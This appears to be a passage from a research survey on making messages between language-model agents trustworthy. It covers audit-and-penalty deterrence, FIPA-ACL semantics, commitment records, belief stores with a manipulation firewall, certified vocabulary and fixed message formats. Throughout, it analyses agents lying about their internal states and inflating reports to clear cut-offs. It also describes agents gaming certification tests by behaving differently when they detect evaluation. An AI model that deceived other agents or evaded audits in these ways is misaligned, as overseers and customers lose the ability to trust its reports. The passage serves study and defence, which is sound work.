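Suppose a lie is worth V = 10 to the order agent and the payments agent detects one lie in five (p = 0.2). The penalty L must then exceed 50 to make lying unprofitable on average. If detection also blocks the refund, the order agent loses the gain as well, so the condition becomes p × (V + L) > V and a penalty above 40 is enough. At a detection rate of 1%, the penalty must exceed 1,000 if the refund still goes through, or 990 if it is blocked.

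A check can catch a false "The tests passed" because it contradicts a log, but a lie about an internal state may not contradict any record. Suppose the order agent doubted that an order was valid but wrote "I am confident". If the order proved valid, there would be no evidence of the lie. If it proved invalid, the agent could have been confident and wrong. A long record might show that the agent's stated confidence is too high on average, but it wouldn't identify any particular lie. As the probability *p* of detecting a lie approaches zero, the penalty needed to deter it grows without limit.

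Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested a combination of explanations, random audits and penalties. One GPT-4.1 agent, the Trader, proposed a trade, and another, the Risk Manager, approved or rejected it. The Trader could attach a short explanation and up to four claims in fixed fields, such as its intent and whether the risk was within the limit. The Risk Manager checked the claims against the simulation's records with probability *q*. Bańka and Chudziak call it an "explanatory equilibrium" when agents keep exchanging such partly checkable reasons because occasional audits and the disadvantage of staying silent make it worthwhile.

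The Risk Manager approved over 96% of borderline trades that complied with the rules when the Trader attached claims, and 9% or less when it sent only the proposal. Fewer than 1% of approvals in this comparison went to trades that broke the rules. Bańka and Chudziak attribute these results to partial verifiability and the threat of audits.

The paper's results give little evidence that audits mattered. Approval was just as high without audits (q = 0). At q = 0.3, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2, even perfect audits give p × (V + L) = 0.9, which is less than the gain of 1, so a Trader that maximised its payoff would lie, ignoring the small cost of writing. Yet only 0.2% of approvals were bad. The rate was still only 0.4% when the gain was 2 and the penalty 1, which should have made lying much more attractive. Something other than deterrence must have kept the rate low, perhaps GPT-4.1's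 ordinary tendency to fill in the fields correctly.

Part of the benefit of attaching reasons also comes from the experiment's design, because the Risk Manager's rules required it to reject borderline proposals without structured claims. The experiment didn't compare structured claims with free text alone, so it can't separate the effect of checkable fields from the effect of giving the Risk Manager more information.

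One of the checkable fields was the Trader's intent, either to hedge (reduce an existing risk) or to speculate. The simulation had assigned this intent and recorded it, so an audit could check the field against the record without examining the Trader's internal state. A real payments agent has no such record of the order agent's intent.

Audits take resources, so an auditor has to choose which reports to check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lets the auditor set a different audit probability for each possible report. An auditor of refund claims, for example, could check large claims more often than small ones. Zhang and colleagues' result is a reason to check some reports of every type, including those that claim nothing.

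### When the sender doesn't know its own state

All these models assume that the sender knows its own state. The order agent knows what refund is due, whether it has a photo, and how likely it thinks the order is to be valid. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) drops part of this assumption by making the sender acquire its information before it communicates. But this information is about the world, and the sender knows what it has learned, whereas a language model may represent a doubt in its activations and be unable to report it.

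Shared interests no longer guarantee an informative message when the sender lacks self-knowledge. If the order agent's interests match the receiver's exactly (a bias of zero), cheap-talk theory allows the agent to reveal everything it knows, but it can't report a doubt it can't detect.

Silence also becomes harder to interpret. An order agent that can't detect its own doubt is like Dye's sender with no photo, and an agent that hides its doubt can look the same. Checkable evidence about the world is less affected, because a test log shows a failure whether or not the agent noticed it.

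The scoring derivation assumes that the agent knows a probability *p* and decides whether to report it. Training on the score works without that assumption, because it favours whatever numbers match the outcomes. The payments agent could get a useful confidence figure this way, though it might not reflect the order agent's internal state.

Penalties can't correct an agent's lack of self-knowledge, and they may do harm. If training used penalties for confidence the order agent reported in good faith, the agent could learn just to say less about itself. An exemption for honest mistakes would avoid this, but to apply it the payments agent would have to know the order agent's internal state when it sent the message.

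## Agent languages that define meaning by belief or by commitment

In the 1990s, researchers tried to rule out insincere messages by definition. They designed agent languages in which sending a message required the sender to be in a certain state of mind, so an agent that told another something it didn't believe was misusing the language. This rule helps a receiver only if someone can detect violations, and nobody had a general way to do that.

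### Messages defined by states of mind

Every message in KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, carries a label for the kind of act it performs, such as "tell" for passing on information. Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin gave the labels a formal meaning in 1994, and *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) reproduces their definition of "tell". Before sending the message, the sender must believe the content and know that the receiver wants to learn of this belief. Afterwards, the receiver knows that the sender believes the content. A "tell" therefore reports the sender's internal state, and it works as defined only if the report is true.

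KQML's successor, FIPA-ACL, came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities. In the standard version of the language, FIPA (2002) defined 22 kinds of message. When agent i sends agent j an "inform" with the content φ, two conditions must hold beforehand, and the message aims at one effect:

preconditions: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

intended effect: Bⱼφ

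Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j either believes φ or believes that φ is false, and Uifⱼφ means that j is uncertain about φ but thinks one answer is more likely. The sender must believe the content and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The aim is for the receiver to believe it too. For example, the order agent must believe that an order is valid before informing the payments agent that it is. The order agent doesn't have to find out what the payments agent believes, but if it already believes that the payments agent has a view, it should use a different message, such as "confirm" or "disconfirm".

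FIPA entitles the receiver to conclude that the sender believes a message's content, but does not guarantee that the receiver will believe it too. That depends on the receiver's trust in the sender's "sincerity and reliability". This is slightly odd, because a receiver that doubts the sender's sincerity has no reason to conclude even that the sender believes the content.

The definitions also cover relayed messages, which are common when several agents share a job. Suppose Alice's assistant asks the order agent to inform the payments agent that Alice approved a refund. Under FIPA's strong version of relaying, the order agent must itself believe that Alice approved the refund before passing the message on. A weaker version lets it report only that the assistant wants to inform the payments agent of the approval.

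In FIPA's agent language, even a promise is a report about the sender's state of mind. FIPA defined "agree" as informing the receiver that the sender intends to do something once a condition holds. If an agent agrees at noon to pay a refund, intends to pay it, and drops the intention at one o'clock, its message was still correct when sent. FIPA's logic does require an agent to keep an intention until it believes it has achieved the goal or can't, but the receiver can't see whether the agent has kept it.

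The logic also assumes that an agent is never wrong about its own attitudes, so it believes φ exactly when it believes that it believes φ. FIPA's scheme therefore can't describe an agent that is sincere but mistaken about itself, such as Qwen in Ferrara's experiment, whose activations reflected a change that it denied.

### The verification problem

FIPA acknowledged that testing whether an agent conforms to these definitions was "not a problem which has been solved". Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, restated the difficulty, which he had set out a year earlier. The task is to determine whether a program, whenever it uses a language, obeys the language's rules about what must be true of the sender when it sends each message. Checking the messages' format is trivial. Checking the rest would be ordinary program verification, which means proving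 that a program meets a specification, except that the specification here is "the sender believes φ", and nobody can say which states of an arbitrary program count as believing φ.

FIPA made this harder by leaving the agent's design open. An agent's goals could be explicit entries in a data structure or implicit in the "programming assumptions of a simple Java or database agent". Vieira and colleagues give the example of old software that a company wraps in a new layer so that it can exchange KQML or FIPA messages. The wrapped software could send "inform" messages, but neither standard determines when the old software believes anything.

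Wooldridge's own solution replaced belief with a notion of knowledge that applies to any program. A program's local state is its current position in its code and the values of its variables. The program knows φ if φ is true in every possible situation of the whole system in which the program has that local state. Suppose the order agent is a conventional program that sets a variable to 1 only after the test tool reports a pass, and sends "passed" only when the variable is 1. Every run in which it sends "passed" includes an earlier passing report, so the program knows there was one, even though it has no database of beliefs. If it also sets the variable to 1 when the tool times out, it doesn't know whether there was a passing report, even when there was one.

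This definition can be checked, but the checker needs the program's code and has to reason about all its possible runs. It is also stricter than sincerity, because a program can know only what is true, so an honest error breaks the rule just as a lie does. Huget and Wooldridge (2004), in *Model Checking for ACL Compliance Verification*, applied automatic verification to the same problem, using agents written in a language with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The technique is meant for systems with a finite number of states. A language-model agent also has a local state, made up of its weights, its context and its position in the reply, but it has far too many possible contexts to search. Software usually picks each token at random from the model's probabilities. By Wooldridge's standard, such an agent would know almost nothing it says, because there is nearly always some possible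 run in which it writes "passed" after a failure.

Some platforms avoided the problem by using the labels without enforcing their meaning. According to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, JADE, a platform for building agents that communicate in FIPA-ACL, did not explicitly account for the language's semantics. The add-on supplied a belief base and some checks, such as one that could stop an agent from sending an "inform" whose content was an action rather than a statement.

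In 1998, Munindar Singh (not the Singh of *Can LLMs Introspect?*) went further, arguing that mental states were the wrong basis for a standard, however well defined. A standard has to let people work out which agent is at fault when an exchange breaks down, but companies that build their agents separately will not let others inspect them. Sincerity was also the wrong requirement for commerce, where agents negotiate and may have reasons to mislead. FIPA's second precondition caused trouble even for honest agents. After two agents had agreed on a price, neither could "inform" the other of it to close the deal, because each believed the other already knew.

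In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) attributes the decline of the first generation of agent languages to this untestability, their cumbersome machinery for shared vocabularies, and their poor fit with the Web.

### Commitments

Munindar Singh proposed defining a message by what it obliges the sender to do. The usual notation for such an obligation is

C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome)

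which means that the debtor owes the creditor the outcome if the condition comes true. Suppose that on 1 June the payments agent writes to a customer's agent: "Return the parcel by 10 June and I will refund $40 by 20 June." This message creates the commitment

C(payments agent, customer's agent, parcel returned by 10 June, $40 refunded by 20 June)

At first the payments agent owes nothing. If a courier scans the parcel at the warehouse on 8 June, the condition is met and the refund is due. Paying $40 on 15 June discharges the commitment. If 20 June passes without a payment, the payments agent has violated it. If the parcel never arrives, the commitment lapses without a violation.

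The customer's agent can release the payments agent from the commitment at any time. But a promise that the debtor can cancel freely is worth little, so designers add rules about when and how the debtor may cancel. For example, the shop could let the payments agent withdraw its offer until the customer posts the parcel, and either treat any later cancellation as a violation or charge $10 for it.

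An observer can settle the matter with the offer, the courier's scan and the bank record. The observer doesn't need to know what the payments agent believed or intended, or even whether it runs on a language model. It also doesn't matter if the agent is wrong about its own beliefs or intentions, because it is bound by what it sent. Similarly, the winning bidder at an auction owes the price even if they didn't mean to buy.

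Commitments also help distinguish some meanings of the same word. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, point out that a "quote" can be either the last price at which a share traded or an offer to sell. Only the offer creates a commitment. If the buyer accepts it, the buyer owes the price and the seller owes the goods. An agent that knows which commitments a message creates can therefore tell which kind of quote it has received.

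Claims about authority fit this approach well. Chopra and colleagues note that when a referee calls a foul, it is a foul, whereas the same word from a player changes nothing. Likewise, if the company's rules give Alice the power to approve refunds of this size, her approval takes effect whatever she was thinking. The payments agent has to check that the message came from Alice and that she has this power, and both facts are in records that are open within the company.

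However, the observer can judge only from the messages it has. In another of Chopra and colleagues' examples, a seller has shipped the goods and heard nothing. The seller can't tell whether the buyer never sent the payment or the payment message is stuck in the network. The software Chopra and colleagues describe lets the seller send up to five daily reminders, which makes a lost message a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Until the two agents have the same messages, they can disagree in good faith about whether one of them has broken a commitment.

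### What a kept promise leaves open

Suppose the payments agent never intended to pay the $40 and made the offer only to get the parcel back, but an automatic job at the shop paid all outstanding refunds on 15 June. The agent's commitment is discharged even though its message was insincere. Another agent might intend to pay but violate its commitment because the bank's system is down. A record of commitments therefore shows how often an agent delivers, which may be all the customer cares about, but not the agent's internal state when it made the promise.

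Claims of fact are harder to express as commitments. The shop could record "The tests passed" as the order agent's commitment that they did, but the tests are over and the agent can't change the result. Promise theory, a related line of work that Liu discusses, starts from the axiom that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. If the shop recorded the claim as a commitment anyway, a lie and an honest error would be the same violation, and somebody would still have to check the test log to detect either.

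Committing to something the order agent can do makes more sense, such as supplying the log on request or repaying the $40 if the order turns out to be invalid. The repayment promise also gives the payments agent some information about the order agent's confidence. Suppose the order agent gains $4 whenever a refund goes through and assigns probability q to the order being invalid. If it promises repayment, its expected gain is 4 − 40q dollars, which is positive only if q is below 10%. An offer to cover the loss then suggests that the order agent thinks the order is at least 90% likely to be valid.

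The inference weakens quickly if the shop doesn't discover every invalid order. If it discovers only half of them, the expected gain from making the promise is 4 − 20q, which is positive for any q below 20%. The inference also depends on the order agent weighing the gain against the loss before it writes. A language-model agent might attach the promise to every order, just as it might write "I am confident" every time, and its operator would have to pay for the orders found invalid.

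### Beliefs in an explicit store

Other researchers kept belief as the basis of meaning and instead changed the agents so that their beliefs could be checked. If an agent keeps its beliefs in a store that others can read, an auditor can compare each message with the store.

AgentSpeak, a programming language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996, works this way. An AgentSpeak agent has a belief base, a list of simple statements such as valid(order17), and a library of plans that a programmer usually writes in advance. Each plan has an event that triggers it and a context that must match the agent's current situation. An order agent might have the plan "when a refund request arrives, if the belief base says the order is valid, tell the payments agent that it is valid". Vieira and colleagues were able to give the language a formal semantics for messages because earlier work had defined exactly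 what it means for an AgentSpeak agent to believe, desire or intend something.

An auditor who sees the message "order 17 is valid" can therefore look for valid(order17) in the belief base. If the programmer left the condition out of the plan, the agent could send the message without holding the belief, and the comparison would reveal the mismatch. If the plan includes the condition, the agent consults the belief base before it can use the plan, so the stored belief also helps cause the message. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that their results formally apply only to AgentSpeak agents.

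Comparing an agent's messages with its stored beliefs can't detect honest errors, in which the agent accurately reports a false belief. Alshammari and Bennis (2026), in *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, design agents for mobile networks that can detect some of their own errors. Each agent stores the set of situations it considers possible and uses messages and observations to rule some of them out. It also predicts what it will observe next. If its predictions are wrong often enough within a recent period, it treats this as a contradiction and revises the set.

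The proposal that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 brings the idea to language-model agents. An agent keeps a graph of beliefs outside the model, and each belief has five fields:

- its strength
- how uncertain it is
- the evidence for it
- how reliable the source is
- how vulnerable it is to manipulation

A language model reads each incoming message and proposes changes to the graph. A filter called the cognitive firewall then blocks changes that are large, are poorly supported by evidence, and exploit a vulnerability.

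In the refund case, the order agent might store "order 17 is valid" with a strength of 0.8 and the order record as evidence. The customer then writes that any decent company would have paid by now. If the model proposes raising the strength to 0.95, the firewall should reject the change, because the complaint adds pressure but no evidence. An auditor could later see the stored belief and its evidence, and judge whether "I am confident" was a fair description of 0.8.

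Similarly, the more agreement among agents looks coordinated, poorly supported or confined to one cluster, the less it can shift a belief. This could help in a chatroom like Huang and colleagues', provided the system recognises that the three attackers are not independent.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype on two sets of attacks. On 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, the system reduced a model's rate of unsafe responses from 67.92% to 8.19%, and it wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 26 of 400 attacks (6.5%) against agents that use tools and memory, the agent selected the attacker's tool. The firewall stopped all 26 and allowed every safe tool. Li and colleagues also report simulations in which the explicit store limits manipulation, but they chose the rules by which beliefs and signals change, so the simulations are more illustrations than tests.

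### Whether the store drives the model

An AgentSpeak agent must match its beliefs against a plan's context before it can act on the plan. A language model has no such step. Software can copy the stored beliefs into the model's context window, but the model also computes its next message from everything else there, including the customer's complaint, and from what it learned in training. The stored value might be 0.8 while the model's activations represent that something about the order is wrong.

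The store's contents also come from a language model, so when the order agent's model writes "strength 0.8" into the graph, that entry is another output, much like a private answer. Agreement between the agent's message and its store shows that the agent's outputs are consistent, which is useful, but both could leave out the same doubt. Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions carried information missing from the probabilities they stated. If the numbers in a belief store are stated in the same way, they probably miss some of that information too.

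Researchers could directly test whether the store affects the agent's behavior by editing it. They could change the strength of "order 17 is valid" from 0.8 to 0.2, leave everything else in the context alone, and see whether the agent's message and next action change. If the message and action rarely change, the store is a log with little effect on what the agent says or does. Researchers could also hold the store fixed and make the customer's letter angrier. If the agent then approves more refunds, the letter is influencing it without going through the store.

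The prototype's results show that the firewall reduces harmful outcomes. A filter that blocks a dangerous tool call can do that whatever the model believes, so the results are good evidence for the filter and provide little evidence about whether the graph describes the agent's state.

Engineers can give the store a practical effect by having ordinary software act on it. The shop could release a refund only if the stored strength is at least 0.9, regardless of what the order agent says. But an order agent whose goal is to get the refund approved then has a reason to write 0.9, like the agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment that exaggerated to get over a cut-off. The gap is then between the store and the activations of the model that fills it, rather than between the message and the store.

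### Commitments in 2026

Defining meaning by commitment avoids this problem because it requires no claim about what drives the model. But the debtor, the agent that makes the commitment, has to exist long enough to fulfil it, and today's agents may not. For example, a payments agent that promises a refund by 20 June may be a process that ends on 1 June, when somebody closes the laptop it runs on.

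In Liu's proposal, the debtor is a person together with a permanent record, which he calls a "civilization". The agents are interchangeable and act on the person's behalf. He argues that this follows existing law, since a model statute adopted across the United States treats an automated agent as "a tool of the person" who uses it. When two people's agents reach an agreement, both records store the commitment. These entries, rather than the delivery of a message, determine what each side owes. Routine updates need no immediate reply, but both sides must sign a judgment that changes what is owed. If the payments agent's process ends, another agent can read the record and pay the refund.

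The proposal would sit above A2A and MCP, which Liu criticises for treating a running agent as the party to an exchange. He mentions that others are connecting commitment protocols to A2A. A task marked "completed" in A2A is only the agent's report, and a commitment would add what A2A does not record, namely what the agent owes if that report is wrong. With only one detailed proposal and a mention of other work, it's too early to call this a revival.

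There is also little evidence yet on how well the proposal works. Liu runs dozens of agents on his own record every day, but the working version covers only agents that serve the same person. His experiment, with 1,908 trials on one model, tested a different part of the proposal, whether a receiver gives too much weight to the first claim it receives. When the model couldn't check anything, it adopted a false claim in 54.2% of trials if the claim arrived first, and in 31.6% if the model had already committed to its own answer. When it had full ability to check, it adopted a false claim that arrived first in only 4.2% of trials. Liu calls the results exploratory because one of the experiment's planned checks failed, and the difference between the first two figures may partly reflect prompts of different lengths. The experiment involved no promises, so it can't show whether agents serving different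 people would keep their commitments or agree on when one had been broken.

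## Restricting agents to tested vocabulary and fixed message formats

Even when a commitment binds an agent to its promise, two agents can disagree in good faith about what the words of the promise cover. Suppose the order agent calls an order valid if its number exists, while the payments agent also requires the return period to be open. A promise to refund every valid order then leads to a dispute that the message record can't settle. To prevent this, operators can limit agents to words that the agents applied to the same cases in tests. Operators can also limit each message to a few fixed fields, so there is less to misread.

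### Certifying a word

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy agent that tells another agent to flag "high-risk" cases. If the policy agent means any case that raises a concern and the other agent flags only severe ones, the two appear to be enforcing the same policy, and the mistake stays hidden until a case that should have been flagged gets through.

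Their test for such mismatches draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who in 1960 described the "stimulus meaning" of an expression as the pattern of situations in which a speaker would assent to it or dissent from it. On this approach, two agents only have to apply a word to the same cases, even if they represent it differently internally.

To test the word "valid", an auditor shows both agents the same past orders, each with a permanent identifier. For each order, each agent assents to calling it "valid", dissents or stays neutral. An order on which both agents take a side counts as a comparison, and a comparison in which one assents and the other dissents is a contradiction. The auditor records the verdicts in a public ledger whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed, so a third party can later redo the count.

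A small sample can make two agents look more alike than they are. The protocol therefore uses an upper limit on the true contradiction rate, called the Wilson bound:

u = [p̂ + z²/2k + z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)] ÷ [1 + z²/k]

Here k is the number of comparisons, p̂ is the share that are contradictions, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. A word passes if u is at most a chosen threshold, such as 5%, and both agents took a side on a large enough share of the orders where at least one did.

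With no contradictions, the formula reduces to z² ÷ (k + z²), which first drops below 5% at 52 comparisons. One contradiction raises the number of comparisons needed to 87, and two raise it to 118. A word with two contradictions in 100 comparisons therefore fails. Its observed rate is 2%, but the bound is (0.02 + 0.0135 + 0.0267) ÷ 1.027, or about 5.9%.

Schoenegger and colleagues present the 95% confidence as a guarantee, but the Wilson bound is an approximation that is slightly too generous for rates this low. If two agents truly contradict each other 5% of the time, the probability of finding no contradictions in 52 comparisons is 0.95⁵², or 6.9%, which exceeds the 5% that 95% confidence allows. The flaw is easy to fix by requiring 59 comparisons, the number an exact calculation gives.

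Once the auditor has a list of certified words, the agents use only those words for decisions they have to agree on. They can still use the rest of their vocabulary to explore ideas and send low-stakes messages. Schoenegger and colleagues call this "core-guarded reasoning".

### Results with simulated agents and language models

In the simulations, two agents applied six colour words to 1,000 events. The auditor used 400 events for certification and the other 600 to measure the results. The threshold was 5%.

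| Difference between the agents' meanings | Disagreement, all words | Disagreement, certified words | Words certified (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only random noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderate | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| High | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The remaining 2% comes from noise. The simulation flipped about 1% of each agent's verdicts at random, so even agents with identical meanings contradicted each other about 2% of the time, and no choice of words could prevent those contradictions. When agents used all six words identically, the noise also made the test reject more than a third of the words on average. The test compared each word on only some of the 400 events, few enough that one or two random contradictions could make the word fail.

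Schoenegger and colleagues report that certification reduced disagreement by 72% to 96%. The 96% comes from the last row, where the agents' meanings were unrelated and no word passed certification in 95 of 100 runs. Certifying nothing was the right result, but disagreement fell mostly because these agents had no certified words left to base decisions on.

The test on language models was much smaller. Schoenegger and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to moderate online content, each on 150 examples with a different mix of labels so that the two would diverge. The vocabulary was "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, so the models could no longer use "harmful" or "escalate" for the decisions a moderator most needs to make.

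Disagreement fell from 5.3% with all six words to 2.6% with the two certified ones. But two words and 50 test events allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% is only one or two contradictions. The looser threshold used here, 6%, may also have mattered, because "sensitive" passed with a contradiction rate of 2%, and two contradictions in 100 comparisons pass at 6% but fail at 5%. The experiment shows that the procedure runs on language models, but it is weak evidence about how much it helps them.

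### Testing again after a change

A certificate describes two agents at one moment. A developer may later fine-tune one of them or change its instructions, or the agents may start to receive different kinds of orders. The protocol therefore periodically repeats the test on a fresh sample of recent events, recomputes the bound, and removes any word that no longer passes.

Schoenegger and colleagues ran a 50-period simulation and changed how one agent used a word in period 10. When they kept the old list of certified words, disagreement on those words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. An operator watching only the overall rate might have seen no problem, since it stayed below 5% on average. Retesting each word identified the one that had changed. Removing it shortened the list from an average of 4.4 words to 3.5 and brought disagreement back to about 2%.

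To recover a lost word, one agent can adopt the other's meaning and the pair can retake the test. This restored the list to an average of 4.0 words. The proposed rule favours the agent with more verdicts on record, but the number of verdicts has little to do with which meaning is better. If the order agent has judged ten thousand orders by number alone, its loose use of "valid" would prevail over the payments agent's stricter use, even if company policy requires the stricter one. Schoenegger and colleagues describe this part as a sketch.

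Until the next test, the payments agent relies on a certificate that may be out of date. Its operator could require a new test after every change to either agent's model or instructions, but each test would need at least 52 new comparisons per word.

### Where certified agents can still disagree

The threshold applies to an average over the sampled events. Suppose 3 of 150 sampled orders were late returns, which the order agent called valid and the payments agent called invalid. If the agents agreed on everything else, the bound would be 4.9% and "valid" would pass, even though the agents disagreed about every late return. A customer who knew this could exploit it. An auditor who knows which cases are difficult can reduce the problem by sampling more of them.

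Neutral verdicts can also let a mismatch through. The simulations required both agents to take a side on only 10% of the events on which either did. If the order agent takes a side on 520 orders, and the payments agent agrees on 52 of them and stays neutral on the rest, the word passes even though the payments agent had no view on nine orders in ten. The "high-risk" example could fail this way if the second agent answered "neutral" for moderate cases.

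The guarantee also applies only to individual words. A decision that depends on five certified words, each with a 5% contradiction rate, could differ between the agents in up to 25% of cases. Agents that agree on "high" and on "risk" may still disagree on "high-risk", so an auditor would have to test the compound separately.

Schoenegger and colleagues tested only pairs of agents. If the order agent and the payments agent contradict each other on 5% of cases, and the payments agent and a shipping agent do so on another 5%, the order agent and the shipping agent could contradict each other on 10%. Ten agents could all judge the same events, which would limit the amount of testing, but a word would have to pass for each of their 45 pairs.

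### Fixed fields instead of free text

Even when agents agree on what every word means, the receiver may not know how to act on a message. Rajagopal, Mendes and Rabinovich (2025), in *From Black Box to Data Contract*, compare "I think this might need escalation" with "I've completed this, should I escalate?" The first agent is stuck and the second has finished, but the software that routes the work has to infer this from the phrasing. Incorrectly structured messages also cause problems in practice. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 12 cases of them, the most common communication fault it found, compared with 6 cases of failed connections.

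Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, propose a format called PACT, which reduces each message to three fields:

- **Action:** what the sender has done, or what the next agent should do
- **State:** the evidence, observation or tool result that supports the message
- **Result:** what the action produced, such as a fact or a revised plan

"State" here means evidence about the task, not the sender's internal state. The sender can reason at any length before writing the message, but PACT keeps only the three fields in the shared history that later agents read. The main purpose is to save tokens, because in an ordinary group every agent rereads everything earlier agents wrote.

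In one test, two agents answered each question together. Each received five of ten paragraphs, including one of the two that contained the answer, so they had to exchange what they found. On the HotpotQA benchmark with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, PACT scored 69.9 for overlap with the correct answer and used 6,704 tokens per question. Agents that shared their full text, including their reasoning, scored 59.5 and used 9,384 tokens. A debate between four agents scored 69.6 but used twice as many tokens as PACT.

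In another test, four agents worked in sequence on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. With the 32-billion-parameter model, PACT averaged 73.7% accuracy and debate averaged 73.6%, but PACT used about a fifth as many tokens. Huang, Wu and Zhang report an average reduction in tokens of 38.7% across all the methods and model sizes they compared.

Much of the gain over full text could come from leaving out the reasoning. The researchers got better evidence for the format by removing individual fields in the HotpotQA test. Without the action field, the score fell from 69.9 to 64.9, and without the supporting state it fell to 65.2. When the agents sent only results, the score fell to 64.3 and they used 12.9% more tokens, evidently because a bare answer left the other agent with more to work out.

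Huang, Wu and Zhang also added the format to two coding tools, OpenHands and SWE-agent, and ran each on 500 real software problems. With the format, OpenHands solved 115 problems, up from 97. SWE-agent solved 121, down from 128, while reading half as much text. The differences in problems solved could be partly chance, but the reduction in SWE-agent's input is too large for that. SWE-agent ran as a single agent, so the format shortened the notes it left for its own later turns rather than messages between agents.

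### The doubts a format leaves out

Huang, Wu and Zhang illustrate PACT with a question about which of two magazines started first. In the free-text version, an agent tells its partner that Arthur's Magazine "looks like" it dates from around 1844 and adds, "I'm not fully certain". In the PACT version, the agent states that the magazine "was founded in 1844". The message shrinks from about 480 tokens to about 40, and they describe the two versions as having the same actionable content.

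Removing the hedge may be right for this question, because the state field quotes a sentence giving 1844 as the year of first publication, and the agent may have hedged only out of politeness. But the format would also have removed a genuine doubt. Suppose the order agent writes, "The order looks valid, but I'm uneasy about the address," and the payments agent receives only "Order valid". The message then conveys more certainty than the sender expressed, so the format has widened the representational gap even though the sender was honest.

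PACT also withholds the sender's reasoning from other agents by design. Reasoning often contains admissions that the final answer leaves out, as Young's hint tests showed. An operator could keep the full reasoning for an auditor, but the payments agent wouldn't see it when deciding whether to pay.

A designer can add a field for doubt to a message format. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) presents the same agent's report in three formats with different degrees of structure, one of which has tags for evidence, confidence and next steps. UpFormat, the protocol that Rajagopal and colleagues propose, lets an agent attach a confidence between 0 and 1 and uses it to decide what happens next. In their example, a model searches for freelancers and reports that it can proceed, with a confidence of 0.45. Ordinary code, not the model, sets the message's status. Because 0.45 is below the cut-off of 0.5, the code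 sends the case to a human regardless of the model's report.

This stops a model from declaring its own work complete, as agents can in A2A. But the status still depends on a number the model wrote. Rajagopal and colleagues note that the same prompt might produce 0.45 in one run and 0.52 in another. The first score sends the work to a human and the second does not, so the routing can differ between runs, although they argue that a fixed cut-off makes it consistent. They have not yet compared UpFormat with other systems.

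Software can fill in some message fields without relying on what the model reports. In the warehouse tasks of *MASBench* (2026), one line of each message follows a fixed template with the sender's position, load, goal and intended action. A second line reports an observation taken from the available evidence, and the language model contributes one short sentence. Automatic checks can reject invented quantities and unsupported coordinates because the simulated warehouse has a record of where everything is. The order agent's unease about an address has no such record, so a similar check could neither confirm it nor detect that it was missing.

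### Shared verdicts and hidden states

The certification test can't be applied to "confident" as it is to "valid", because the protocol requires events that both agents can observe, and an internal state isn't one. Both agents can look at order 17 and say whether it is valid. If the auditor asks whether they are confident about order 17, each answers about itself, so different answers don't contradict each other. The auditor could instead show both agents a third agent's message and ask whether its author sounds confident, but that would test how they read the wording, not whether the author was confident.

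Even for "valid", agents can give matching verdicts while tracking different things. Quine illustrated this with a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", and speakers would assent and dissent in the same situations either way. For agents, the difference can have practical consequences. The order agent might judge validity by the customer's record and the payments agent by the date of return. If reliable customers have always returned their parcels on time and unreliable ones have always been late, the two agents will agree on every past order, but they will disagree when a reliable customer is late.

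Agents can agree on what a word means and still use it insincerely. If the order agent knows that an order is invalid but writes "valid", certification only ensures that the payments agent understands the false claim. The fixed labels in Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' experiment left little room for misunderstanding, yet agents under pressure often chose one label in public and the other in private.

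The certificate depends on agents being honest, because the protocol assumes that their verdicts reflect how they actually use a word. The ledger can prove what an agent answered, but not whether it would apply the word the same way in its actual work. An order agent that benefits from approved refunds could use "valid" strictly during the test and loosely afterwards.

Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In February 2026 they argued that an agent would have to recognise the test, foresee how its answers affect which words it may use, keep up the pretence across all the events, and later switch back, and they thought this "likely beyond current architectures". According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated.

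An agent that suspects it is being tested may not change its behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their success rates on safety tests. Telling them what the test was for changed those rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or incorrect.

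This complicates certification, because an agent that has to say whether "valid" applies to one order after another can probably work out that somebody is checking its use of the word. That awareness can distort the result even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trying to look good. A model that applies the textbook meaning of "valid" in a bare list of questions may apply a different one when an angry customer is waiting.

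Schoenegger and colleagues suggest random timing and held-back test events as safeguards for more capable agents. These would make it harder for an agent to prepare for a test, but the questions would still look like a test. The auditor could instead mix test orders into the order agent's ordinary work and record which ones the agent calls valid. The test orders would have to match real orders in every respect, including whatever the agent normally gains when a refund goes through.

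## Agent cards and other published self-descriptions

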